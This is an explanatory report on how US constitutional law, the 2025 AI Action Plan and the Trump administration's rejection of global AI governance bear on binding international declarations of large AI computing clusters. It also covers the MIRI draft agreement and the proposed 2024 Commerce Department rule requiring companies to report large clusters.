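# US domestic politics and binding international declarations of AI computing clusters

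## What a compute declaration is and who in Washington must agree to one

A compute declaration is a government's statement to other governments or an international body listing the large AI computing clusters on its territory or under its control. A cluster is a large group of AI chips networked to train or run AI models together. Several proposed AI agreements start with such declarations because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips. A government that wants assurance about another country's AI work can begin by asking where those chips are and how many there are.

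No agreement requires the United States to make a compute declaration, and no president has sent such an agreement to the Senate. Judgements about how one would fare in Washington are therefore based on the text of proposals, US constitutional law and the record of comparable agreements, mostly in arms control.

### What a declaration would contain

A declaration could cover who owns a cluster, where it is, how many chips it holds, how much electricity it draws and what its operators use it for. Outsiders can check some of this. An H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of measure, draws about 700 watts, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much power as a small city, and its transmission lines are visible in satellite images. Use is the hardest item to verify because those images don't show what the chips are computing. It is probably also the item that companies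 and armed forces have most reason to guard.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example of a declaration as part of a draft agreement. Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Their draft goes far beyond declarations and would also ban large training runs and restrict research. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. The rest of the agreement depends on the declaration, because inspectors cannot monitor chips that nobody has located.

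The draft sets a low threshold, covering any set of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s if the chips are in one place, have fast enough links or work together over a network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building would exceed the threshold. Scher and colleagues chose the number by working back from their training limits. Under optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the level at which monitoring of a training run would begin, and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, the level above which training would be illegal. Many smaller firms and laboratories would therefore have to declare their chips, as would the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle that own very large cloud data centers.

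Within 120 days of entry into force, each state would submit a register of its clusters. For all the AI chips in them the register must give:

- the location;
- the type and quantity of chips;
- serial numbers or other unique identifiers, where available;
- the interconnects, meaning the links that join the chips.

The state would update the register at least every 90 days. The register would not include the owner's name or the power supply. Other articles cover how the clusters are used. A state would report any training run above the monitoring level before it starts, and operators might have to declare their workloads. States would also give 14 days' notice before transferring AI chips, even domestically, and wait for approval. On a plain reading, a US company moving servers from Virginia to Texas would need an international body's consent.

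Declarations would go to the Coalition Technical Body, whose head would answer to an Executive Council made up at first of only the United States and China. The body's staff would have to protect commercial and state secrets, but it would have to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both governments so that each could run its own checks. Each government would therefore see the other's entire register.

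The MIRI draft's register includes military and intelligence data centers. Arms control agreements often contain a national security exclusion, a clause that lets a government keep chosen sites or activities out of declarations and inspections. Under the draft, verification at sensitive sites could instead rely more on automated methods and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring, and they admit that separate rules for such sites could seem unfair to other parties.

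They also sketch a hypothetical slower path. The United States and China would first make limited declarations, then exchange confidential annual disclosures on high-consequence AI systems, including data center locations and capacities. Other countries would join with voluntary disclosures, and binding duties would come later. Collecting the data in stages also looks more realistic than meeting the 120-day deadline. In the paper's own timetable, domestic authorities register clusters of 10,000 chips or more on the first day but do not reach those of 16 chips until the second year.

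### The four legal forms

International lawyers call any binding agreement between states a treaty. US law uses the word more narrowly, and whether an agreement counts as a treaty under US law determines who votes on it. The table compares the forms of agreement described in *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. The 60-vote figure is the threshold for cloture, the Senate vote to end debate, which most legislation must pass.

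| Form | Votes needed | Binds in international law? | Can it compel a company? | How a later president can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | Yes | Only if it takes effect as domestic law by itself, or Congress passes implementing legislation | In practice alone, though the constitutional question is open |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majority in both houses, and usually 60 senators for cloture | Yes | Yes, if the act of Congress imposes the duty | Probably alone, unless the statute restricts it |
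| Sole executive agreement | None | Yes | Rarely; it normally needs authority in existing law | Alone |
| Political commitment | None | No | No | Alone, at any time |

An Article II treaty, the form of agreement the Constitution describes, needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block it, and neither party comes close to holding 67 seats. The Senate can also attach conditions to its consent in a resolution of ratification, and the president must accept them to ratify the treaty. Senators worried about military data centers could use that resolution to demand a national security exclusion, though the other countries might have to agree to it.

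Arms control agreements have usually been treaties, and the Senate has tried to keep it that way. When it consented to several of them, it declared that any agreement obliging the United States to limit its forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" must come to it as a treaty. A 1961 statute allows either a treaty or further legislation. No one has tested whether a compute declaration falls under either rule. A register of chips limits nothing by itself, so a president could argue that it needs less congressional approval. That argument would be much harder to make for the full MIRI draft, which includes training caps and foreign inspectors.

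A congressional-executive agreement, such as the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), is a binding agreement that Congress backs by ordinary law. Congress can authorize the agreement in advance, approve the finished text, or do both. The CLOUD Act of 2018 may be the nearest model for compute data. It lets the executive conclude data-sharing agreements with foreign governments, provided that they meet detailed requirements, including strong privacy protection. A compute statute could similarly fix in advance what data may leave the country and who may receive it.

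The president makes a sole executive agreement on his own constitutional authority, but the extent of that authority depends partly on Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* (2025) explains that courts apply a test from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the *Youngstown* steel case of 1952. Presidential power is greatest where Congress has authorized an act and weakest where Congress has forbidden it. Jackson called the area where Congress has been silent a "zone of twilight". In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld an agreement that settled claims against Iran in return for the release of American hostages, largely because Congress had long accepted such settlements. Congress has no comparable history of accepting compute declarations. A president who made one alone would start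 in the zone of twilight, and his authority would be at its weakest if a statute forbade the transfer of cluster data to China.

Some agreements don't fit neatly into these categories. An executive agreement can rest on an earlier treaty, if one covers the subject. The Obama administration also defended several agreements by arguing that it needed no new act of Congress because existing law already let it carry them out. Mulligan records the objection that the Constitution, a ratified treaty or a statute must authorize the making of an agreement, and that power to carry one out is not enough. The dispute matters for compute because, if some statute already let an agency collect cluster data, a president could claim that he needed no further authority to promise that data to other countries.

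A political commitment, such as the Helsinki Accords of 1975, is an international promise that has no legal force but can carry moral and political weight. Since September 2023 the State Department has had to report significant non-binding instruments to Congress, but the law exempts those that rest on defense or intelligence authorities. An exchange of cluster data between intelligence services might therefore never appear in those reports.

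The executive branch mostly chooses which form an agreement takes. The State Department weighs eight factors, including the risks to the nation as a whole, past practice, the preference of Congress and whether the agreement can take effect without new legislation. For a binding declaration that covers private data centers, those four seem to favor involving Congress. But the factors are internal guidance, and courts have largely avoided ruling on the choice. One appeals court held that the choice of form for NAFTA was a political question that judges should not answer.

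A more formal type of agreement may not stop a later president from withdrawing. In the nineteenth century, Congress and the president ended treaties together, but in the twentieth it became normal for presidents to withdraw alone. When members of Congress sued to stop President Carter from ending the defense treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. In 2020 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that only the president can decide to withdraw, so Congress could not require 120 days' notice before he left the Open Skies Treaty. That opinion binds only the executive branch. The office also holds that the president may leave a congressional-executive agreement unless the statute authorizing it restricts him, though some scholars dispute this.

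The MIRI draft would make withdrawal harder by requiring a departing state to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over its covered clusters or make them permanently inoperable. A president who ignored these requirements would break international law, but the record gives little reason to expect a US court to stop him.

### Why Congress cannot force an agreement on a president

Congress can stop or shape an agreement far more easily than it can start one. The Supreme Court has said that the president alone has the power to negotiate treaties. The Senate must consent to a treaty by a two-thirds vote before the president can ratify it, but that vote does not bind the country unless he does.

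The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) describes what Congress can do instead. It can pass non-binding resolutions, some of which helped bring about the North Atlantic Treaty and the founding articles of the World Bank. It can authorize agreements that meet stated objectives and promise them a fast vote. It can also require the president to submit a text and wait before it takes effect, and it can withhold money.

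The Office of Legal Counsel holds that a law ordering negotiations can intrude on the president's foreign affairs power if it dictates the time, scope or objectives of the talks. One appeals court agreed, in a case about a statute that directed the secretary of state to negotiate a convention on sea turtles. Congress has continued to pass such laws. Presidents have sometimes signed them without complaint and sometimes announced that they would treat them as advice.

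A Congress that favors declarations could require companies to report their clusters to a US agency, overriding a veto if necessary, but it could not force an unwilling president to conclude an agreement to send those reports abroad.

### Why a duty on companies needs domestic law

An international agreement binds the United States, but private companies own most of the chips and most of the serial numbers and network plans that a register like MIRI's would require. The government therefore needs a legal means of getting the data before it can comply.

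A treaty supplies that means only if it is self-executing, so that courts can enforce it without a further act of Congress. Many treaties are not self-executing, either because their text shows they aren't or because the Senate made this a condition of consent. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that a president cannot make such a treaty enforceable on his own, so his memorandum telling a state court to honor a treaty duty did not become federal law. Lower courts have said that criminal penalties and public spending need legislation whatever a treaty provides. A reporting duty without penalties or inspectors would be weak, so a serious compute treaty would almost certainly need implementing legislation, the domestic law that makes companies and agencies do what an agreement requires. Congress passed such a law for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, and the Commerce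 Department issued regulations for companies.

Implementing legislation must pass the House of Representatives, which has no vote on treaties, and it gives opponents a second chance in the Senate. If Congress failed to act, Mulligan notes, the United States would remain bound internationally and could be in default.

If a president instead made a political commitment to share cluster data, no foreign government could claim a breach of law if it went unmet, but the president could still share only what agencies already held, what existing statutes let them demand, or what companies chose to give. Scher and colleagues would likewise have owners report to domestic authorities first, and would leave the chips in private hands.

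### Whose consent matters

Four groups can advance or block a compute declaration, but only the White House and the Senate have a formal say. The White House decides whether to negotiate, in what form and on what terms, and a later White House decides whether to stay in. In the Senate, 34 votes can defeat a treaty and 41 can hold up most implementing legislation, so a determined minority has influence over almost any version that compels companies.

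The hyperscalers have no vote on a declaration, but they hold much of the information it would contain. Without a statute, their cooperation is voluntary, and they have a commercial reason to dislike a register that foreign governments can read.

The defense agencies, including the intelligence services, run their own data centers and use commercial ones. The president commands these agencies and could overrule any objections they had to a declaration. But senators would ask agency officials whether a declaration exposed military work, and a treaty that those officials publicly opposed would have little chance of reaching 67 votes.

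## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the refusal of international AI bodies

A compute declaration needs a president willing to negotiate one. The second Trump administration set out its approach to AI diplomacy in *America's AI Action Plan*, released on July 23, 2025. According to *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the plan was written by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, the president's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, acting as national security adviser. President Trump had ordered the plan in January 2025, the same month he repealed President Biden's executive order on AI, which was the basis for a planned rule that would have required companies to report large clusters.

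### What the plan tells agencies to do

A short section of the plan, "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", names six organizations "and others" that have proposed AI frameworks or strategies: the United Nations, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the G7, the G20, the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for telecommunications), and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (which coordinates internet domain names).

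The White House objects that too many of these efforts:

- call for burdensome regulations;
- use vague codes of conduct to promote cultural agendas that do not fit American values;
- show the influence of Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

The plan cites no particular rule or code. Although its section heading is about Chinese influence, only the last objection concerns China. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* suggests that regulations and codes of conduct annoy the administration more than Chinese influence does.

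The section's one recommended action is for the State and Commerce departments to use the US position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to argue for AI governance that promotes innovation, reflects American values and counters authoritarian influence.

The plan is less hostile to international AI governance than commentators often suggest when they call it a rejection. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, for instance, describes it as opposing any AI governance framework created by an international body. The White House criticizes "too many" of the existing efforts, not all of them, and supports like-minded nations working together. The two departments could hardly use American influence inside bodies that the United States had left. In its passage on export controls, the White House also wants to avoid "sole reliance" on multilateral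 treaty bodies, which leaves them some role. The section on governance bodies doesn't mention registers of chips or clusters, so it neither proposes a compute declaration nor rules one out.

At first, Kratsios largely followed the plan. Two weeks after its release, he used an address to Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation ministers in South Korea to promote American exports, saying that the United States wanted to be the "global partner of choice" as AI spread (Kratsios 2025, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*). This approach owes something to the contest over 5G mobile networks. Meridian's *A Conversation with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, an account of an event held the day after the plan came out, says that many countries installed equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and later found it too cumbersome to replace, even when they had security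 concerns. If American technology became the default in the same way, the United States would have less need for a committee to write standards.

### How the position hardened

The UN General Assembly agreed by consensus in August 2025 to set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. On September 24, the day before the dialogue's launch, the Security Council held a debate on AI. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automated transcript of the meeting, records Secretary-General António Guterres asking for coherent global regulatory frameworks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that countries that do not trust each other need verifiable agreements, as they did for nuclear weapons, and that researchers were working on verification through software and hardware. His remarks came close to making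 the case for a compute declaration, but he did not propose one.

Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that it "totally" rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. The UN press summary, *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*, also records this rejection. He did not distinguish between good and bad efforts, as the plan had left room to do. A strict reading of his statement might not cover a body that only collects information, but the administration's conduct suggested a broader refusal. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the United States was alone in pushing back and stayed away from the launch of the dialogue. The analysts interpreted Kratsios as skeptical of voluntary compacts as well as UN rules.

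The refusal of international AI bodies was a new US position. CSIS notes that the first Trump administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. The Biden administration joined the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. Early in 2025, the second Trump administration declined to sign the Paris AI summit's non-binding declaration, but officials had not yet rejected global governance outright. No statute required any of these changes, and a later president could reverse them without one.

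A month after the Security Council debate, American diplomats repeated the position at the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) describes control of AI through the UN "or other global bodies" as counterproductive, so moving a registry out of the UN would not by itself meet the objection. In the same statement, the diplomats called compliance with existing arms control agreements essential and said that AI would increase confidence in them. The administration therefore refused international control of AI but still accepted, at least in principle, that states can owe each other duties about weapons.

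Kratsios used his broadest language at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that the United States totally rejected "global governance of AI", this time without limiting the point to centralized control. He criticized the UN dialogue for its "atmosphere of fear" and told other governments that putting their people first did not mean joining efforts that were purely symbolic or that sacrificed self-determination. The White House's official summary, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), contrasts the global governance it rejects with "real AI sovereignty". Yet the speech also announced a new World Bank fund among the programs to help developing countries buy American AI, so the administration evidently did not object to an international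 institution that paid for adoption.

The State Department sounded less absolute in June 2026. At an event held by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg called the administration highly skeptical of supranational governing bodies. But he saw potential benefits in coordinating with other countries on "real-world harms" such as cybersecurity threats, deepfakes and risks to physical infrastructure. According to Nextgov, he added that the administration had not yet decided how to proceed. His examples did not include undeclared clusters, so a government that wanted a compute declaration would have to connect it to one of the harms he listed, most plausibly cyberattacks.

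Later that month Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at the second summit of Pax Silica, a US technology initiative with partner countries. He urged governments to treat AI as an opportunity and to pursue "innovation sovereignty", which IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) explains as the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. So the administration was willing to promote an international AI text when it chose the partners and the text did not restrict development.

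Kratsios returned to the Security Council on September 23, 2026. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme of control" but supported international dialogue on emerging technologies. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* quotes his condition that dialogue must not "drift towards global governance". Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted this stance even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

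### The sovereignty argument

Sovereignty is the reason Kratsios has developed most fully. In New Delhi he argued that AI governance has to be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people. At the Security Council in 2026 he added that Americans' own representatives would legislate for them, and that other countries should do the same for their people. The argument seems to be that voters can remove a legislature that regulates badly but can't remove an international regulator.

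That objection is serious for some compute agreements. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, would require an international body to approve the movement of AI chips even within the United States. A duty to report is narrower, and American representatives would have approved it if it came as an Article II treaty with implementing legislation. In New Delhi, Kratsios presented a choice between symbolic efforts and surrendered self-determination. That choice omits an agreement in which a state accepts one narrow obligation and can later withdraw.

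CSIS found that many governments that supported the UN dialogue also stressed their sovereignty over AI and their right to shape the scientific panel. They apparently saw no contradiction between asserting their sovereignty and attending.

Supporters of the American position worry about what such meetings could lead to. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a commentary on Kratsios's 2025 speech, praises him for making clear that the UN would not dictate American AI policy. An annual discussion has no power to do that, but the worry has some basis because the UN advisory body that proposed the dialogue in 2024 wanted it to work toward a multilateral governance framework. A compute declaration would raise the same worry more strongly, because the register in the MIRI draft is the foundation for limits on training.

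The administration also uses "sovereignty" in a commercial sense. For Kratsios, a country is sovereign in AI when it owns and uses the best available technology, and he offers American technology as the way to get there. *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues instead that buying the full package would leave partners dependent on American suppliers, much as many offices came to depend on Microsoft's software. In New Delhi, Kratsios promised infrastructure that buyers would own, with sensitive data under their control. Even if that promise holds, it gives foreign governments no information about the clusters inside the United States.

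### Innovation and the dispute over risk

One argument against international rules is that they would slow useful innovation and concentrate power. Kratsios told the Security Council in 2025 that broad overregulation stifles innovation and makes governments more likely to use AI for tyranny. In New Delhi he compared AI with nuclear power, which he thinks went unused for decades because of fear, and said that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts out developing countries.

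Kratsios gave no estimate of these costs, which would depend greatly on the design. A law that capped training runs would directly limit what companies could build, while a declaration of existing clusters would require staff time, record-keeping and protection for trade secrets. The costs of a declaration would be small for the largest firms, since by Kratsios's own figure four American companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. The complaint about entrenching incumbents would be stronger under a threshold as low as the MIRI draft's.

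The refusal partly reflects a disagreement about whether AI poses dangers large enough to need international rules. In 2025, Kratsios described "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation, alongside social equity and what he called climate catastrophism. CSIS identifies this skepticism as one of the administration's reasons for refusing global governance and notes that other governments repeatedly raised the same risks in their speeches. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will see even a cheap register as a waste, so evidence of harm may do more to persuade the White House than arguments about the burden of reporting.

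Microsoft and Meta took part in the launch of the UN dialogue, a forum the US government avoided. Microsoft's president spoke about closing gaps in capacity between countries, while Meta encouraged other governments to follow the Action Plan. Neither position amounts to support for declaring clusters, but both companies saw some value in the forum.

### Competition with China

China supports a central role for the UN in AI governance. At the 2025 debate, its executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, also attacked technological barriers and "high fences around a small yard", which CSIS takes as a reference to American export controls. CSIS analysts think China sees UN governance as a way to reduce the American lead and gain influence. From Washington's perspective, a UN registry would give a rival a say over a technology in which the United States is ahead. The Irish Times' *Are global controls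 needed for AI?* (2026) still describes China as not opposed to oversight within a UN framework.

The rivalry can also be a reason to stay in these bodies. If Chinese influence there is the problem, American diplomats could outvote or outargue their Chinese counterparts, as the plan instructs. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, a comparison of the two countries' AI plans, welcomes that instruction but criticizes the American plan for treating partners mainly as customers or obstacles. CSIS warns that the later refusal deepens a leadership vacuum that China appears ready to fill. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that by the summer of 2026 the UN forum had a second session scheduled for May 2027 and China wanted an alternative institutional structure.

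The refusal also does wider diplomatic harm. Trump's speech to the General Assembly, given the day before Kratsios's 2025 appearance, was not specifically about AI, but *Trump’s UN Speech Puts the Benefits of Global Cooperation at Risk*, by Esther Brimmer of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that it in effect dismissed the need for international cooperation on global problems. Chatham House adds that withdrawing from multilateral institutions and losing expert officials could make the plan's own "global alliance" harder to build. The critics have a good case that absence reduces American influence over what the UN does. Their case that it does much harm in the short term is weaker, since CSIS itself says that meaningful global governance is difficult without the leading holder of the technology, and the administration can therefore be fairly confident that little will happen without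 it.

### The plan's own wish to track chips

The White House objects to international rules but wants to know where many of the world's AI chips are. The Action Plan tells the Commerce Department and two White House offices to explore location verification, which uses features that show where an advanced chip is, to ensure that chips are not in "countries of concern". Commerce would also work with intelligence officials to enforce export controls worldwide. They would watch for places where buyers divert chips and then expand checks on how customers there use them, especially where Commerce has no export control officer.

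Smuggling explains much of the interest. Chatham House cites a *Financial Times* report that at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia processors reached China in the three months after Trump tightened export controls. The White House expects allies to help, and the plan suggests using secondary tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule against those that sell adversaries goods that American companies may not sell them. The rule extends US export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology.

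These checks overlap with a compute declaration, since both depend on reliable information about where chips are. Location checks could show that an exported chip had turned up in the wrong country. But they would not produce a full count of China's clusters, some of which may use Chinese-made chips, and they would give foreign governments no information about American ones. A declaration would be reciprocal, and the United States would have the most to list because it had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in 2025, according to Chatham House. The administration probably objects less to tracking chips than to letting others track American ones.

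### Which declarations this position leaves open

The classification below is an inference, because the officials were speaking about AI governance in general. Neither the plan's section on governance bodies nor Kratsios's 2025 and New Delhi speeches discuss a duty to declare clusters.

| Design | Closest official position | Inferred result |
|---|---|---|
| Registry run by the UN | Kratsios's rejection of control by international bodies, then of global governance altogether | Excluded |
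| New treaty body with powers over chips or training | The United States objection to control through "other global bodies" | Excluded, even if Washington had a seat on its council |
| Voluntary statements at a UN forum | Support for dialogue in 2026, but contempt for symbolic efforts | Unlikely |
| Exchange among allies | The White House preference for like-minded partners and controls agreed in small groups | Open |
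| Direct exchange with China | Kratsios's preference for cooperation between statesmen and for bilateral diplomacy | Open, but with strong reasons against it |

A UN registry is the option most clearly ruled out, because it would put an international body in charge of information about American companies and give China a voice in how that body worked. Limiting the registry to receiving reports would weaken the objection to centralized control, but Kratsios's later warning about drift would still apply.

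A direct exchange with China would not need an international body. Each government would hold the other's data, with no third party supervising. The American statement to the First Committee expressed readiness to engage with countries, and the AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 shows that refusing global bodies does not prevent bilateral talks. The United States would also gain an official Chinese account of China's total capacity, which export enforcement cannot supply. If the lists included serial numbers, Beijing would have to admit to holding smuggled chips or omit them and risk discovery. That makes the exchange more attractive to Washington and harder for Beijing to accept.

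The same rivalry with China is also a reason for the US to oppose a declaration. The White House calls denying adversaries access to advanced computing a matter of national security, and a list of the largest American clusters would help an adversary choose targets for spying or sabotage. American diplomats have also complained of persistent non-compliance with arms control by "certain states", so the administration would want some way to check a Chinese list. Another obstacle is that China publicly prefers the UN as the central body and would have to accept a channel outside it.

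Allies might object to being left out. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* describes apparent disagreement within the US administration over how to treat China, and European leaders' fear that a deal with Beijing could change any part of American policy. Starting with allies would fit more easily with the Action Plan, but it would leave out China, whose clusters Washington most wants to know about.

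## The US rule that would have made companies report large clusters

Under an order from President Biden, the Commerce Department surveyed AI companies in January 2024 and in September proposed a rule requiring regular reports on their large clusters. The reports would have gone only to the US government, but this is the closest the United States has come to collecting the data that a compute declaration would need.

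### What the order and the proposed rule required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties. The first applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose AI models capable enough to pose serious security risks. They had to report on their training runs, on how they protected the finished models from theft, and on the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behavior. Under the second, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power. A hyperscaler that rented out all its chips and trained nothing itself would still have had to report its large clusters.

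The department gave the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls. On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The rule it proposed that September, in the Federal Register (2024), would have turned the survey into a routine:

1. Four times a year, on fixed dates, a company would email BIS about any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or any new cluster above the threshold, that it had under way or planned for the next six months.
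2. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one.
4. A company with nothing further to report would confirm this for seven quarters in a row and could then stop until it had new activity.

The draft regulation listed the topics that the questions had to cover, and every specific item concerned models. The list omitted location and computing power, which the order required companies to report for clusters. BIS would presumably have asked for both anyway, since the list was open-ended, but the contents of the cluster register would have depended on a questionnaire that officials had not yet written.

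The duty to report also depended more on legal nationality than on location. It applied to US citizens and permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. Some reports would therefore have covered American-owned clusters abroad, which the host government might expect to declare itself. The definition of who had to report does not mention federal agencies, so a president who also wanted to declare military or intelligence clusters would have needed to get that information directly from the agencies.

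### The powers behind the rule

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defense, rather than asking Congress for a new law. Under 50 U.S.C. 4555 (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*), the president may demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony from any person, as far as he thinks this necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The power extends to studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Courts can enforce subpoenas, and anyone who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a hyperscaler, but its executives would take the prospect of prison more seriously.

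The section requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it begins, and to be sure that no federal agency already has adequate data.

BIS therefore had to connect AI to defense. Its officials argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. They said the government had to know whether those models would be available, reliable and secure against attack, and what adversaries might do with similar ones. Most of this reasoning supports reports about models. BIS justified reports about clusters more briefly, saying the government needed to know how many US companies had the hardware to develop such models so that it could decide whether to stimulate more development. This is a conventional question about industrial capacity that fits the Act fairly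 well. BIS did not claim to need the data to negotiate with another country or verify an agreement.

The Obama administration argued that existing law can give a president enough authority to make an international agreement. The Act arguably lets a president collect cluster data, so under that argument he could also promise to hand the data over, if he could overcome the Act's confidentiality clause.

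### How large a cluster had to be

Until Commerce set its own threshold, the order applied to machines in a single data center that were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), a law firm's summary of the proposed rule, gives the same computing speed as 100 exaflops. BIS kept that computing speed but raised the link speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the single-data-center condition, so neighboring buildings with fast enough connections could count as one cluster. It also excluded sparsity, a technique in which a chip skips calculations involving zeros, from the calculation of computing speed. Nvidia's advertised speeds often include sparsity, which doubles them.

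The number of chips this represents depends on the number format. A chip works faster when it stores each number in fewer bits, at some cost in precision. According to Nvidia's specifications, the server version of the H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit floating point without sparsity. The threshold in that format is:

10<sup>20</sup> ÷ (9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 101,000 H100s

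The chip is twice as fast in 8-bit format, so about 50,500 would be enough. BIS specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as Nvidia also counts them, but BIS did not name a number format. The rule referred only to the theoretical maximum "for AI training", and developers use both formats for training. A company with 75,000 H100s could therefore have read the rule as either requiring it to report or not.

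The number format determined whether the best-known cluster of the time exceeded the threshold. Elon Musk announced in September 2024 that his company xAI had switched on Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis. Its theoretical maximum was 9.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second in 16-bit format, about 1% below the threshold, and nearly double the threshold in 8-bit format. xAI later said that it had doubled the number of chips, which would put the site above the threshold in both formats.

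BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models or clusters. The zero is odd, because BIS had already required companies to answer a survey. It may have been keeping their answers confidential, or it may not have known how to count the companies.

A threshold of 101,000 H100s is about 6,300 times the 16-H100 threshold in the MIRI draft treaty. At the price Scher and colleagues used, the chips alone would cost about $3.2 billion, and at 700 watts each they would draw about 71 megawatts, not counting cooling. No university laboratory or small firm would exceed the threshold by accident. Companies would have reported only a few very large sites, most of them probably already visible to satellites.

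A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, running at its theoretical maximum, would take just under 12 days to complete a training run at the model threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Real clusters run well below their maximum, and at 40% of it the same run would take about a month. The rule would therefore have covered clusters that could train a reportable model in weeks. A smaller cluster could still train one more slowly, but BIS would then have learned of the cluster only through the report on the training run.

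The threshold would also have needed regular revision, because it takes fewer chips to reach 10<sup>20</sup> as chips get faster. The order required Commerce to update its technical conditions as needed. A fixed number in a treaty would also become outdated, but no agency could change it alone.

### What the industry asked for

BIS took comments until October 11, 2024. Three business associations filed on the last day: the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents business in general. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also submitted *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024). Several of these groups asked for an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request government records.

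| Organization | Frequency | Scope | Confidentiality | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | Every six or 12 months, with 60 days to answer questions | Essential data only, and a simple confirmation for clusters already reported | Published security protocols, a safer channel than email, FOIA exemption | One consistent way of measuring compute |
| SIIA | Every six or 12 months | Only data critical to national security, with room for explanations | Isolated storage, strict access controls, clarity about FOIA | One consistent way of measuring compute |
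| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Every 12 months | Clearer instructions, including whether to report the same cluster again | Confidential treatment, secure storage, FOIA exemption | No request |
| Center for Data Innovation | No request | Adjusted duties for open-source models | No request | Model performance in place of computing power |

None of the four opposed reporting itself. CCIA said it supported the government's efforts and wanted to make sure the process was "tailored, appropriate, and subject to necessary safeguards". The Center for Data Innovation said the data would help the government understand the industry's capabilities and weaknesses. The three associations wanted the reporting requirement to be lighter and more secure.

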